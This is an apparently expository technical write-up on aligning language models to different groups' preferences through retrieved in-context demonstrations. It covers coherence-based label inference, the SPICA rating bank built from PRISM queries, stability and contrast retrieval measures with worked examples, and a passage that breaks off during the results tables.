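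The grid leaves out some conflicts. The residency scenario sets independence against care for family and neighbors, which are self-direction and benevolence in the ten-value version. The 12-pair library excludes this conflict because the two values are not on opposite sides of the circle. Using all 45 pairs would include it, but would still leave out the question about lying to a friend, which sets honesty against kindness. In the questionnaire that Zhang and colleagues use to measure Schwartz's values, being honest and caring for the people around you both belong to benevolence, so a grid that only pairs different values can't include this conflict.

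The list of 56 values has a separate entry for honesty, but 56 values make 1,540 pairs, or 16,940 cells with 11 topics. A longer list would still not cover group A's reason for preferring that a model decline, which concerned the proper role of a model, not honesty or kindness. The legal experts raised several such concerns, and a grid of users' values would not have prompted any of them.

### Inferring a group's labels from coherence

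Language models can label the queries and responses as well as write them. Some labels describe the response itself, such as which values it expresses, and models are reasonably good at assigning these. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of three human annotators at 0.75, about the same as the annotators' ratings did with one another (0.76). Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a weaker correlation of 0.48 between their model's ratings and those of 51 participants.

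A bank must also record what the members of a group think of a response, which is harder to find out. Asking a model which values it holds in a given setting is an unreliable way to do this. Shen and colleagues gave models a country and a topic and asked how far they agreed with a value. In a separate prompt, the models chose between an action that reflected that value and one that went against it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between the two answers, GPT-4o-mini scored highest at 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18.

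In June 2026, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, tried a different approach that skips the general question. They apply a search method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that fit together. It relies on the idea that opinions within a group are connected, so that knowing a group's position on some issues makes its position on others easier to guess. The procedure is as follows:

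1. Choose a group, such as a country or the supporters of a party, and collect items to label. An item can be a survey question, a pair of responses to compare, or a question with one answer that may or may not represent the group.
2. Give every item a random label.
3. Hide one label at a time, and use a base model (one that has had no fine-tuning) to calculate how probable that label is given all the others. Together these probabilities make up the coherence score.
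4. Propose a change to a label. Keep the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck early. Accept fewer harmful changes as the search goes on.
5. Repeat the search from several random starting points, and keep the labels with the highest score.
6. Put the labeled items into the prompt as demonstrations, together with a description of the group, ahead of the new query.

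For items $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, a standard way to write the score is

$$S(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i, \{(x_j, y_j)\}_{j \neq i}\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the base model gives to a label. The score is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest.

Suppose the three items ask whether group A wants a model to decline questions about lying to a friend, ending a marriage and changing religion, and the search happens to start with the labels "yes", "yes" and "no". Given the first two labels, the model will probably give "yes" a higher probability than "no" for religion too, so changing the third label raises the score. But three "no" labels would be about as consistent with each other as three "yes" labels, so only the model's existing associations with the group can favor the right set over its opposite.

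Mahbub and colleagues compared the inferred labels with labels from people on four datasets, using the same items in both cases. The human label was the majority answer in the group. These are the results for the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.1:

| Dataset | Groups | Task | Inferred labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | countries | predict the most common survey answer | 71.7% | 71.2% |
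| OpinionQA | Democrats, Republicans and independents | predict the most common survey answer | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | people who prefer one of four conversation styles | pick the preferred response | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | political groups | write a response that represents the group | 4.29 out of 5 | 4.44 out of 5 |

Inferred and human labels both did clearly better than a prompt that named the group but had no demonstrations. On the first three datasets, the two kinds of label scored within a percentage point of each other. The fourth dataset is closest to a scenario bank's purpose, since the model has to write a response and not just choose one. Human labels had their largest lead there, though it was still small. A model judge, whose scores usually track human ratings closely, scored those responses.

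The inferred labels were individually less accurate than the human ones, so something besides accuracy must have helped. To find out what, Mahbub and colleagues altered the inferred labels to make them less consistent with one another but equally accurate. Performance fell by about eight points on each of the two survey datasets and by less on the others. On GlobalOpinionQA, demonstrations with the less consistent labels worked no better than no demonstrations at all.

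Consistent mistakes seem to do less damage than scattered ones, probably because the model can still pick up a pattern from them. Han's failed example, in which neighboring prompts had a mix of refusals and compliant answers, fits this explanation. It also suggests that a retrieval system should select demonstrations for their consistency with one another as well as their individual quality.

How well the method works depends on the model and the group. Mahbub and colleagues repeated the comparison with six models on the four datasets, and inferred labels beat human labels in eight of the 24 combinations. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the largest model did as well with inferred labels as with human ones, and most of the others got between half and two-thirds of the benefit that human labels gave. The smallest model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, did worse with inferred labels than with no demonstrations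 on three of the four datasets. The demonstrations improved results a lot for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant improvement for Nigeria and Russia, and made results worse for Brazil. Results also improved for Democrats and Republicans, but not for independents.

### What is lost when nobody in the group is asked

The first thing lost is the record of disagreement within a group. ICM gives each item one label, so a near-tie like group B's looks the same as unanimous approval. Majority labels from people also hide these splits, so the close match in the table is between two simplified versions of each group's views.

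Searching for coherence may also make a group look more uniform than it is. People often hold combinations of opinions that don't predict each other. A community might want models to stay out of marriages but speak frankly about religion, perhaps because of a local experience that few texts mention. If the base model assigns that combination a low probability, the search will tend to replace it with a more probable one. Independents gained nothing, perhaps because they have no party line for the model to reconstruct.

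Inferred demonstrations also contain no new information about the group. They help the model use what it learned in training, including errors and outdated information. For a group that the training data covers poorly, the result could be a consistent stereotype. As a partial remedy, Mahbub and colleagues suggest using the search to find the labels that are hardest to predict from the others, asking people those questions, and leaving the rest to the model. For underrepresented groups, this worked better than collecting the same number of human labels on arbitrary questions.

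That is a sensible use of a small budget, but it misses questions on which the model is confident and wrong, so a team would also need to ask members of the group to check a random sample of the confident labels.

People can also object to things that no label covers, and the legal experts were free to write their own responses, whereas ICM can only assign the labels it is given.

The checks on ValueActionLens suggest that outsiders miss problems too. The AI experts judged 96% of the actions they assessed to be harmless, while annotators from the relevant cultures judged 80% to be harmless. The two groups may not have assessed the same actions, so differences between the samples could explain part of the gap. If the annotators were right, about one action in five could cause harm in the setting for which the model wrote it.

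## A bank built from real conversations and rated by four groups

The bank that Chen and colleagues built for *SPICA* includes individual people's ratings of every scenario, which the legal cases and the model-written sets lack. Its queries come from real conversations, two language models wrote the responses, and 544 Americans from four groups rated them.

### Choosing queries from PRISM

PRISM is a public collection of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people held with 21 language models in late 2023. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They asked each person for six conversations, two of each type:

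- unguided, about anything at all;
- values guided, about something important to the person, such as work, religion or family;
- controversy guided, about something that people in the person's community or country disagree on.

Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Chen and colleagues dropped the unguided conversations because most were simple requests for information, which give groups little to disagree about. Kirk and colleagues' topic analysis supports this. Unguided conversations leaned toward recipes, travel and popular culture, while controversy-guided ones leaned toward abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict. But job searching was a typical values-guided topic, and climate change had no clear link to any of the three conversation types, so this rough filter kept some tame queries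 and probably dropped some contentious ones.

After light cleaning, the two remaining types contain 4,875 conversations, according to figures in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). *SPICA* drew 585 queries at random, about 12% of that number. It put 360 in the bank for retrieval, used 150 to tune the retrieval method and choose a prompt format, and kept 75 for the final test.

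Drawing at random from real conversations is easy, but it makes poor use of raters' time. Chen and colleagues found that many scenarios illustrated similar values and that many queries had no response people would argue about. Repetition is hard to avoid with this source, and at least seven religious and seven irreligious people in PRISM asked "Does God exist?" A grid of values and topics would have spread the queries more evenly, but some of them would have had to be invented. PRISM's participants also wrote about controversies in their own countries, while everyone who rated the *SPICA* scenarios was in the American pool.

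### New responses in five classes

PRISM already has rated responses to every query, but Chen and colleagues replaced them all, in line with their objection to having people rate only what existing models wrote. Each PRISM response was also rated only by the person who had asked the question, so the ratings normally can't show whether a group agrees about it. The responses were short as well, because Kirk and colleagues had told the models to stay within 50 words.

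Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 write new responses. Each model answered every query three times in each of five response classes, which were adapted from the legal workshops. They repeated each class because a model's output varies between runs.

| Class | What raters read about the strategy | What the model's instructions required |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | politely declines to help further | decline whatever the question is, explain why, and suggest somewhere else to ask |
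| High-level | gives brief facts and no opinions | state objective facts tersely, with no suggestions even if the user wants them |
| Specific | gives detailed facts and no opinions | state objective facts with sources and links, and make no suggestions |
| Multi-perspective | explores responses that suit different values | describe the values people may hold and write the response that each kind of person would prefer |
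| Opinionated | takes a stance or recommends something | give the most helpful answer even if some would call it harmful, argue for it and don't hedge |

The last two classes are new and let the bank record whether people want a recommendation. To make room, the team dropped the content warning, which no legal expert had chosen, and the follow-up question, which many had liked. A group that prefers that the model ask for more information therefore cannot express that preference in this bank.

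A model doesn't always produce the class of response it is told to, because its safety training may interfere or the class may not suit the query. If GPT-4o is told to take a side on abortion but lays out both, the bank stores a balanced answer and its ratings under "opinionated". Chen and colleagues therefore asked raters to judge first the concrete response, then the general strategy, regardless of how well the response had carried it out. Demonstrations that show an example response use the first rating, and those that give the model an instruction use the second.

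This helps only in part. When two of the five responses are alike, raters have fewer real alternatives to compare, a problem that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The strategy ratings are also weak because raters saw only the short description in the table's middle column, while a demonstration built from an instruction contains the model's full instructions. A rater who is happy for a model to take a stance may not approve of one that gives its answer "even if some may consider it to be controversial or harmful".

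### The raters and their workload

The four groups combine party affiliation (Republican or Democrat) with whether a person regularly takes part in religious activities. Chen and colleagues chose these attributes because earlier surveys had linked them to opinions about AI, and because Prolific could supply enough people of each kind.

Each rater saw 15 queries, with one response from each class per query, for a total of 75 responses. Both ratings ran from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate), with 3 meaning undecided. The median rater took 30 minutes, including five attention checks, which comes to about $6 at $12 an hour.

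Only the 360 retrieval queries and the 150 tuning queries needed these ratings, because separate raters judged the outputs for the 75 test queries. That leaves 510 scenarios, each with one set of responses from GPT-4o and another from Llama-3. The numbers fit together exactly:

$$544 \text{ raters} \times 15 \text{ queries} = 8{,}160 = 510 \text{ scenarios} \times 4 \text{ groups} \times 2 \text{ models} \times 2 \text{ raters}.$$

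The study collected 81,600 individual ratings from four groups of 136 people each. But each group's view of one model's responses to a given scenario comes from only two people.

### How much two people can tell

In the earlier example, Group B's ratings put setting out both sides slightly ahead of declining. That order might have changed if the study had reached only two of the group's three members.

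| Raters reached | Decline | Set out both sides | Recommend the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | 3.0 | **3.5** | 2.0 |
| B1 and B3 | 2.0 | **4.0** | 3.0 |
| B2 and B3 | **4.0** | 2.5 | 2.0 |

With B1 and B3, the group seems to prefer by a clear margin that the model present both sides, but with B2 and B3 it seems to prefer by an even wider margin that the model decline.

Agreement is as hard to judge as preference. If a share $p$ of a large group favors one response and the rest favor another, two members picked at random will agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For an evenly split group, that is 50%, so half of the questions that divide it evenly would look like consensus. For a group split 80 to 20, it is 68%, which is not much higher. A retrieval system that selects for agreement will tend to pick out pairs that agreed by chance.

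Each rater saw only one of the three concrete responses in a class, so the two raters in a group may have judged different texts, and at least one response went unrated by each group. The strategy ratings avoid this problem because everyone judged the same description. They could also be pooled across the two models' sets to give four raters per group, although the raters would have read different responses just beforehand.

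Research on rater numbers suggests that two raters are far too few for a reliable picture of one item. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) studied how well disagreement over toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses can be traced to groups of raters. Its estimates improved quickly as raters were added and leveled off at around 20 per comment. Its measure of polarization can't be calculated for two people. *SPICA* has a total of eight raters across the four groups for each model's responses to a scenario, and raising that to 20 would take 1,360 people at the same workload. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) studied a different task, deciding which of two models better matches human judgments. It found in simulations that one common error measure required at least 25 raters, even with 1,000 items.

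People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated the same response to the same prompt twice and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points out of 100. The paper searched only for differences that large, so the count doesn't show how common they are. A five-point scale hides the smaller differences, but a 50-point difference would change a rating by about two points.

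Much of this noise averages out when researchers compare two retrieval methods over 150 queries. But a user's prompt contains only a handful of demonstrations, which is too few for the noise to average out, and a scenario that misrepresents the group becomes part of the model's instructions.

### Keeping individual ratings

For each scenario, a system built on this bank needs to store

- the query and its text embedding, which Chen and colleagues computed with an OpenAI encoder;
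- the responses, sorted by class;
- every rater's ratings of the responses and strategies;
- every rater's party and religious practice.

Storing one average per group would take less space, but the groups could not be redrawn later. With individual ratings, a developer can combine the religious Republicans and religious Democrats into one group and have four raters per scenario without collecting new ratings. Chen and colleagues similarly merged all four groups to represent the general public. Overlapping groups can share ratings, and a developer needs to recruit new raters only for groups that the existing raters don't cover.

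Coverage runs out quickly, though. Suppose a developer wants a group that makes up 20% of the raters, perhaps people under 30, and that they are spread at random over the scenarios. Of the eight people who rated a scenario, the chance that fewer than two belong to the new group is

$$0.8^8 + 8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^7 \approx 0.50.$$

Half of the scenarios would have one rating from the group or none. And no regrouping is possible on an attribute that nobody recorded.

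### Whether party and religion make good groups

Chen and colleagues grouped people by politics and religion because they wanted participants who were likely to disagree and easy to recruit. They don't recommend aligning models on that basis. They also made no extra effort to find representative members, so the ratings are weak evidence of what religious Republicans, for example, think in general. None of the groups includes people who identify with neither party.

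A more basic objection is that demographic labels may predict people's judgments poorly. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Its predictions improved slightly when it was given a rater's age, gender, race and education, and much more when it was given the rater's individual identity. For people who were not in the training data, the four attributes barely improved predictions. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) instead describes each rater's values in a short text inferred from that person's ratings. Groups formed from these descriptions explained the ratings better than the most predictive demographic groups did.

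This is weaker evidence against these four groups than against demographic groups in general. Orlikowski and colleagues didn't test party or religious practice, which are closer to a person's beliefs than age or race. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that the more raters differed in religiousness, the more they disagreed over toxic comments. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), religion, education, income and occupation were among the attributes that best separated Europeans whose values commercial models match from those whose values they don't.

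It is also unclear whether a developer should align to each individual instead of to groups. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to try models trained on their earlier ratings. A model trained on a person's own ratings scored only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than one trained on everybody's. Most participants had rated just a few conversations, which is little data for learning an individual's preferences. *SPICA*'s raters also saw only 15 queries each.

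Grouping raters by their ratings would be a reasonable middle course, and the bank could support a simple version. Two raters picked at random usually have no scenario in common, so they can't be compared query by query, but every rater judged the same five strategies 15 times. Averaging each rater's ratings by strategy would show who generally wants a model to stay out of an issue and who wants it to take a stance, regardless of party.

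Groups of this kind might also ease Chen and colleagues' worry about social division. Models that give Republicans and Democrats the answers each side prefers could please both while pushing them further apart, and could become echo chambers. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping a small number of groups with strong shared norms, and balancing this kind of alignment with efforts to find common ground. Users may also object to being sorted. On average, *PRISM-X* participants rated the acceptability of methods that learn from people's ratings and stated wishes at 74 out of 100, and that of methods that infer preferences from information such as demographics and chat history at 53. *SPICA* learns from ratings, but a service that assigned users to a group by party and religion would still be relying on demographics. The service could avoid this by letting users choose the group whose ratings they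 want.

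## Ranking scenarios by similarity, agreement and strength of preference

Because the bank stores individual ratings, a system can use them to choose both which scenarios to show and which response to show with each. Chen and colleagues rank scenarios by how similar the stored query is to the new one, how much a group's raters agree, and how strong each rater's preferences are. They adapted the measures of agreement and strength from the return potential model, an account of social norms that the psychologist Jay Jackson developed in the 1950s and early 1960s.

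### Norms as curves of approval

*A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles* (Jackson, 1963) plots a range of possible behavior on one axis and, on the other, the approval or disapproval each act would bring from other people, which Jackson calls the return. The highest point of the curve marks the behavior the group considers ideal. People usually call that point the norm, but Jackson uses the word for the whole curve, because the curve also shows what the group disapproves of.

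Jackson collected ratings for these curves from staff at four state mental hospitals. In one situation, a patient whose wife is visiting asks the staff psychiatrist if he can go home with her for three days. Staff members rated six possible reactions, each more authoritative than the last, on a nine-point scale from high approval to high disapproval. Each person made 252 ratings across 42 situations in about an hour.

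Two groups can have the same ideal but very different curves. The model describes the differences with several measures, including these:

- Crystallization is how closely the members agree about each act.
- Intensity is how strongly they approve or disapprove.
- The tolerable range is the part of the behavior axis that they find acceptable.

*Opinions as Norms*, a telephone survey study of communication behavior, multiplies intensity (how strongly people feel) by crystallization (how much they agree) to get normative power, so strong feelings have little normative power if people disagree. Jackson (1975), in *Normative Power and Conflict Potential*, treats the potential for conflict as the complement of this power.

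*ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) also applied the model to text, using comments from 13 Reddit communities. It estimated how formal, sarcastic or supportive a comment was and predicted its upvotes minus its downvotes. To separate style from content, it used a language model to rewrite each comment along one dimension, for example by turning "ty!" into "thank you", and compared the predictions for the two versions. This produces curves for a whole community cheaply, but net votes don't show disagreement. A comment with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes has the same score as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes. Measuring crystallization requires separate ratings from individual people, which a scenario bank has.

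In a scenario bank, the five response classes replace the behavior axis. The classes have no strict order, because a multi-perspective answer is not simply "more" of something than a specific one. A curve drawn through them would therefore mean little. Calculating agreement and strength of preference does not require an order.

### Stability and contrast

Stability is the adapted form of crystallization. For each response class $y$ of a stored scenario $x'$, it takes the variance of the group's ratings, which is the average squared distance from the group's mean. It then averages over the classes and reverses the sign, so that higher values mean more agreement:

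$$g_{\text{stability}}(x') = -\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{p \in G}\big(r_p(x', y) - \bar r_G(x', y)\big)^2$$

Here $Y$ is the set of response classes and $G$ is the group. The value reaches its maximum of 0 when all members give the same ratings.

Contrast draws on intensity and the tolerable range. It takes the variance across the response classes within one rater's ratings, then averages over the raters:

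$$g_{\text{contrast}}(x') = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{p \in G}\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\big(r_p(x', y) - \bar r_p(x')\big)^2$$

where $\bar r_p(x')$ is the mean of everything that rater $p$ gave in this scenario.

In the invented ratings of the question about lying to a friend, group A has a stability of −0.15 and a contrast of 2.37. Group B has a stability of −1.70 because its members wanted different things, and B3's ratings, all 3s, lower its contrast to 1.85. The question therefore scores higher on both measures as a demonstration for group A than for group B.

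Contrast differs from intensity because it depends on how much a rater's ratings vary. A rater who gives every response a 1 has strong feelings but a contrast of 0, just like B3. That makes some sense for a system that has to choose between responses, but it also means that contrast can't distinguish a group that objects to every response from a group that doesn't care.

The printed formula for contrast could mislead anyone who reimplements it, because Chen and colleagues use the same symbol, $\bar r(x', y')$, for the mean in both the contrast and stability formulas. In the stability formula, it stands for the group's mean for one response class. If it meant the same in the contrast formula, both formulas would average the same squared differences, and contrast would be minus stability. But they describe contrast as the variance between different behaviors for each rater, which requires each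 rater's own mean. The weights they report also support this reading, because a regression can't separate the effects of two measures that are exact opposites.

### Fitting the weights to retrieval error

A system needs to know how much each measure should count. Chen and colleagues settle this by checking how well the ratings stored with a scenario match people's ratings for a different query. For one set of ratings $r(x)$ on the new query and another set $r(x')$ on the stored one, the retrieval error is

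$$L = \Big(\sum_{y \in Y}\big(r(x, y) - r(x', y)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Several people rated each query, so they calculate the error for every pair of raters, one from each query, and take the average.

They call $L$ the root mean squared error (RMSE), but the printed formula has a sum where the mean should be. With five classes, this makes the result $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.24) times too large. The same scenario still ranks first, since every error changes by the same factor, but the errors are harder to interpret. An error of 1.5 indicates a typical gap of 1.5 points between two people's ratings if the calculation divides by five, and only about 0.7 points if it doesn't. The reported averages are mostly around 1.5, and a gap of 0.7 points would be surprisingly close agreement between individuals rating different, often contentious queries, so the calculation probably did divide by five. The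 errors below assume that it did.

For a new query from a user, nobody has rated the responses yet, so the system has to predict the error. It uses a weighted sum,

$$\bar d(x, x') = w_d \, d(x, x') + w_s \, g_{\text{stability}}(x') + w_c \, g_{\text{contrast}}(x') + c,$$

where $d(x, x')$ is the cosine similarity of the two queries and $c$ is a constant. The result works as a distance, so the scenario with the lowest value ranks first. Useful measures should therefore have negative weights. The procedure is as follows:

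1. Pair a tuning query with a stored scenario, and calculate the similarity, stability and contrast.
2. Calculate the actual retrieval error from the group's ratings of both.
3. Across many such pairs, use linear regression to find the weights and the constant that predict the error with the smallest squared mistakes.
4. For a new query, calculate $\bar d$ for every scenario in the bank and retrieve the lowest.

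The 150 tuning queries and 360 stored scenarios allow 54,000 pairs. These provide less evidence than their number suggests, because stability and contrast depend only on the stored scenario, so a group has at most 360 different values of each. Stability and contrast also give each scenario a fixed bonus or penalty for the group. A developer can calculate this in advance, which keeps retrieval fast, but a scenario with a large bonus may keep appearing for queries barely related to it.

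Predicting retrieval error is not quite the same as finding good demonstrations. Averaged over all pairs of raters and over the classes, the squared gap between their ratings is

$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\big(\bar r_G(x, y) - \bar r_G(x', y)\big)^2 - g_{\text{stability}}(x) - g_{\text{stability}}(x').$$

The first term compares the group's average opinions on the two queries. The last term raises the error whenever the stored scenario's raters disagreed, regardless of the new query. A regression would therefore tend to favor stability even if stable scenarios were no better at showing what the group prefers on average.

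A scenario where every rater gave every response a 3 would not help the model decide how to respond, yet its error can never exceed 2, because no rating on a five-point scale is further than that from 3. Contrast is meant to keep such scenarios out, but the regression sets the weight of contrast by how well it predicts the error, so the weight may not favor scenarios with strong preferences.

### Two scenarios compared

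Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, and the bank has two candidate scenarios. Scenario A asks about becoming a vegetarian and has a similarity of 0.80 to the new query. Scenario B asks whether it is wrong to wear fur and has a similarity of 0.65. Two people from the user's group have rated both scenarios (the ratings are again invented for this example).

| | Refusal | High-level | Specific | Multi-perspective | Opinionated |
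|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first rater | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A, second rater | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B, first rater | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| B, second rater | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

In scenario A, the raters disagree completely about refusals and specific answers. Those two classes each have a variance of 4 and the other three have a variance of 0, so the stability is −8/5, or −1.6. Each rater's scores have a mean of 3, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 8, so the contrast is 8/5, or 1.6. In scenario B, the raters agree on everything, so the stability is 0. The squared distances of each rater's scores from their mean add up to 10, so the contrast is 10/5, or 2.0.

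With illustrative weights of −0.3 for similarity, −0.2 for stability and −0.1 for contrast, and a constant of 2, the distances are

$$\bar d_A = 2 - 0.3(0.80) - 0.2(-1.6) - 0.1(1.6) = 1.92$$

$$\bar d_B = 2 - 0.3(0.65) - 0.2(0) - 0.1(2.0) = 1.605.$$

Scenario A is the most similar, but B has the highest full score. Ranking B first seems right because the group's average for A is 3 for every class, so a demonstration based on A would have no preferred response to show.

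Scenario A still earns a contrast bonus because each rater had a clear preference, even though the preferences were opposite. This bonus (0.16) cancels half of the disagreement penalty (0.32). A product such as normative power would penalize A more, because strong preferences could not make up for a lack of agreement.

The weights also determine how much similarity can affect the ranking. If scenario A's query were identical to the new one, its similarity would be 1, but its distance would fall only to 1.86, still higher than B's. A system with these weights would therefore rank B, whose query is about fur, above an exact copy of the user's question.

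Suppose somebody later rates the five classes of response to the meat question 2, 3, 4, 4 and 2. The retrieval error for scenario B is 0.63. For scenario A it is 0.89 with the first rater and 2.00 with the second, or 1.45 on average. The predicted distances were too high in both cases, but the ranking is still correct because it depends only on their order.

### Four ways to write the demonstration

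The system then has to turn the chosen scenario into text. Chen and colleagues start every prompt with the same general instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. This instruction alone produces the control response. For in-context alignment, they add a sentence introducing examples, then the retrieved queries.

Below each query, the prompt contains either the best-rated option alone (a positive demonstration) or the best and the worst (a contrasting one). The options are either stored responses or the instructions that produce a class of response. Scenario B would lead to these four versions:

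| Format | What follows the question about fur |
|---|---|
| Positive response (P-R) | the stored multi-perspective answer, labeled "Appropriate" |
| Contrasting responses (C-R) | the same answer, and the stored refusal, labeled "Inappropriate" |
| Positive instruction (P-I) | the instructions for a multi-perspective answer, labeled "Appropriate" |
| Contrasting instructions (C-I) | the same instructions, and those for a refusal, labeled "Inappropriate" |

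Han's prompts and URIAL's are closest to the first format but lack the label. A response shows the model the tone and level of detail that a group likes, but it also brings in material about fur that is irrelevant to an answer about meat. An instruction to describe different values and answer for each transfers more easily to another topic.

Contrasting demonstrations show the model what to avoid, which it would otherwise have to infer from positive examples. However, they make the prompt longer. The contrasting instructions for a refusal also directly order the model to refuse whatever the user asks, and the model might follow that order despite the label above it.

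The system labels each option by averaging the group's ratings and picking the nearest of the rating scale's five descriptions, from "Inappropriate" through "Undecided" to "Appropriate". If a group dislikes every response to a query, even the best one can be labelled "Somewhat Inappropriate", and the positive formats would then show the model only that response. For scenario A, both options in a contrasting demonstration would be labelled "Undecided". Ranking by stability and contrast should make both outcomes less common, but a minimum rating for the best option would rule them out.

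### What the regression learned

Chen and colleagues fitted separate weights for each of the four groups and for all four merged. They repeated this for each model's responses and for both kinds of rating (of concrete responses and of strategies), giving 20 sets of weights. Their chart doesn't print the values, but it shows that most weights were negative, as they should be if the measures are useful. The two kinds of rating led to similar weights.

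Similarity usually had a smaller weight than stability or contrast. Chen and colleagues had expected this because similarity scores cover a different range of values. But cosine similarities between the queries in a bank may differ by a few tenths, while stability on a five-point scale can run from −4 to 0, so similarity would need a *larger* weight to have the same influence on the ranking. Its small weight suggests that the group's ratings mostly determined the ranking and that the content of the new query mattered much less. Multiplying each weight by the typical spread of its measure would check this.

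For the two non-religious groups, similarity sometimes had a positive weight, so a closer query counted against a scenario. Chen and colleagues suggest that non-religious people may see different religious topics as less alike than religious people do. If so, a non-religious group's preferences for answers about prayer would not reliably predict its preferences for answers about religious schools, even though the texts are similar.

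The regression method may also explain the positive weight. For any given query, nearly all of the 360 scenarios are about something else. If the fit used all pairs, the weight mostly reflects whether a slightly related scenario predicts ratings better than an unrelated one. It is then a poor guide to the few closest scenarios, which matter most for retrieval. A straight line also can't represent a benefit that appears only at high similarity. And if the true slope is close to zero, the estimate may be positive by chance. Whatever the cause, a developer should be wary of using a positive weight, because the system would always choose the less relevant of two scenarios with equal stability and contrast.

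Stability mattered more than contrast among the merged raters, while the separate groups showed no consistent pattern. Chen and colleagues think this suggests that examples of widely shared values work best when a model has to serve everyone.

### Variance from two raters

With two raters, the variance for a response class is a quarter of the squared difference between their ratings, so it can only be 0, 0.25, 1, 2.25 or 4. If ratings followed a bell curve, the typical error in this estimate would be about 140% of the true variance, compared with 53% for eight raters and 32% for 20. Averaging over the five classes would reduce the two-rater error to about 63% if disagreements about different classes were unrelated. Real ratings don't follow a bell curve, but these figures give a fair idea of the size of the error.

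Scenario A could rank first even if the group is evenly split on it. Suppose half of the group agrees with the first rater and half with the second. If both raters came from the same half, the bank would record a stability of 0 and scenario A's distance would fall from 1.92 to 1.60, just below scenario B's 1.605. The demonstration would then present specific facts as appropriate and a refusal as inappropriate, or the reverse, depending on which half the raters came from.

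Contrast is less fragile because each rater alone is enough to measure it. In this example, it is 1.6 for any pair of raters. It is still noisy when some members of a group care much more than others.

Regression also tends to underestimate the effect of a measure that contains a lot of random error, so stability may be more useful than its weights in the separate groups suggest. The merged group's eight raters measure stability more accurately, which could partly explain its greater importance there.

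The stability formula divides by the number of raters, so a variance calculated from two raters is, on average, half the true value. This doesn't change the ranking if every scenario has two raters. But if a developer forms a new group from the existing raters, some scenarios may have only one rater from that group. A single rating has no variance, so these scenarios would get a stability of 0, the best possible score. Dividing by one less than the number of raters and leaving out scenarios with a single rater would fix this bias, though not the noise.

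## What the comparison with similarity-only selection found

Chen and colleagues ran three tests of group-informed retrieval, which ranks scenarios by similarity, stability and contrast together. They compared stored ratings with new ones, tried the four prompt formats, and asked new raters to judge finished responses. Group-informed retrieval clearly beat similarity-only selection in the comparison of stored and new ratings. On finished responses, its lead was small and not statistically significant, and may have come from the prompt format.

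### Retrieval error

For the retrieval test, each method picked scenarios from the bank for the 150 tuning queries. Members of every group had already rated responses to those queries, so the team could calculate the retrieval error (the gap between the ratings stored with a scenario and the ratings for the new query). Averaged over the four groups, the error fell from 1.602 with similarity-only selection to 1.419 for GPT-4o's responses, a drop of 11%, and from 1.597 to 1.435 for Llama-3's, a drop of 10%.

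| Group | GPT-4o, similarity-only | GPT-4o, group-informed | Llama-3, similarity-only | Llama-3, group-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | 1.524 | 1.263 | 1.476 | 1.299 |
| Non-religious Democrats | 1.644 | 1.475 | 1.707 | 1.694 |
| Religious Republicans | 1.710 | 1.500 | 1.556 | 1.119 |
| Non-religious Republicans | 1.531 | 1.439 | 1.650 | 1.627 |

The religious groups gained more with both models. Chen and colleagues think this is because more of these groups' preferences apply across many topics and depend less on the particular query. A scenario on another subject can then be a good guide, as with the friend question and the question about God.

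This test favored group-informed retrieval because the team had fitted its weights on the same 150 queries. That advantage is probably modest, since there were only three weights and a constant to fit. Chen and colleagues say the result is not surprising.

A bigger problem is that the ratings used to choose a scenario also helped to score it. Agreement between a stored scenario's raters lowers the error regardless of how well the scenario fits the new query. The squares of 1.602 and 1.419 differ by about 0.55, so the whole improvement would follow if the variance between raters were lower by about that much in the retrieved scenarios. That is not a large change, since two raters who are two points apart on a response already have a variance of 1. A stricter test would need new queries and also new raters for the retrieved scenarios, since two people may have agreed by chance.

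### The format test

The team then recruited 240 people to compare the prompt formats, again on the tuning queries and always with group-informed retrieval. For each query, a participant rated responses from "System A" to "System E" on the usual scale from 1 to 5. Four systems each used a different format, and the other gave the control response, which the model wrote without demonstrations. A format's score is the participant's rating of its response minus their rating of the control.

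| What the demonstrations contain | GPT-4o | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| One positive instruction | +0.07 | +0.01 |
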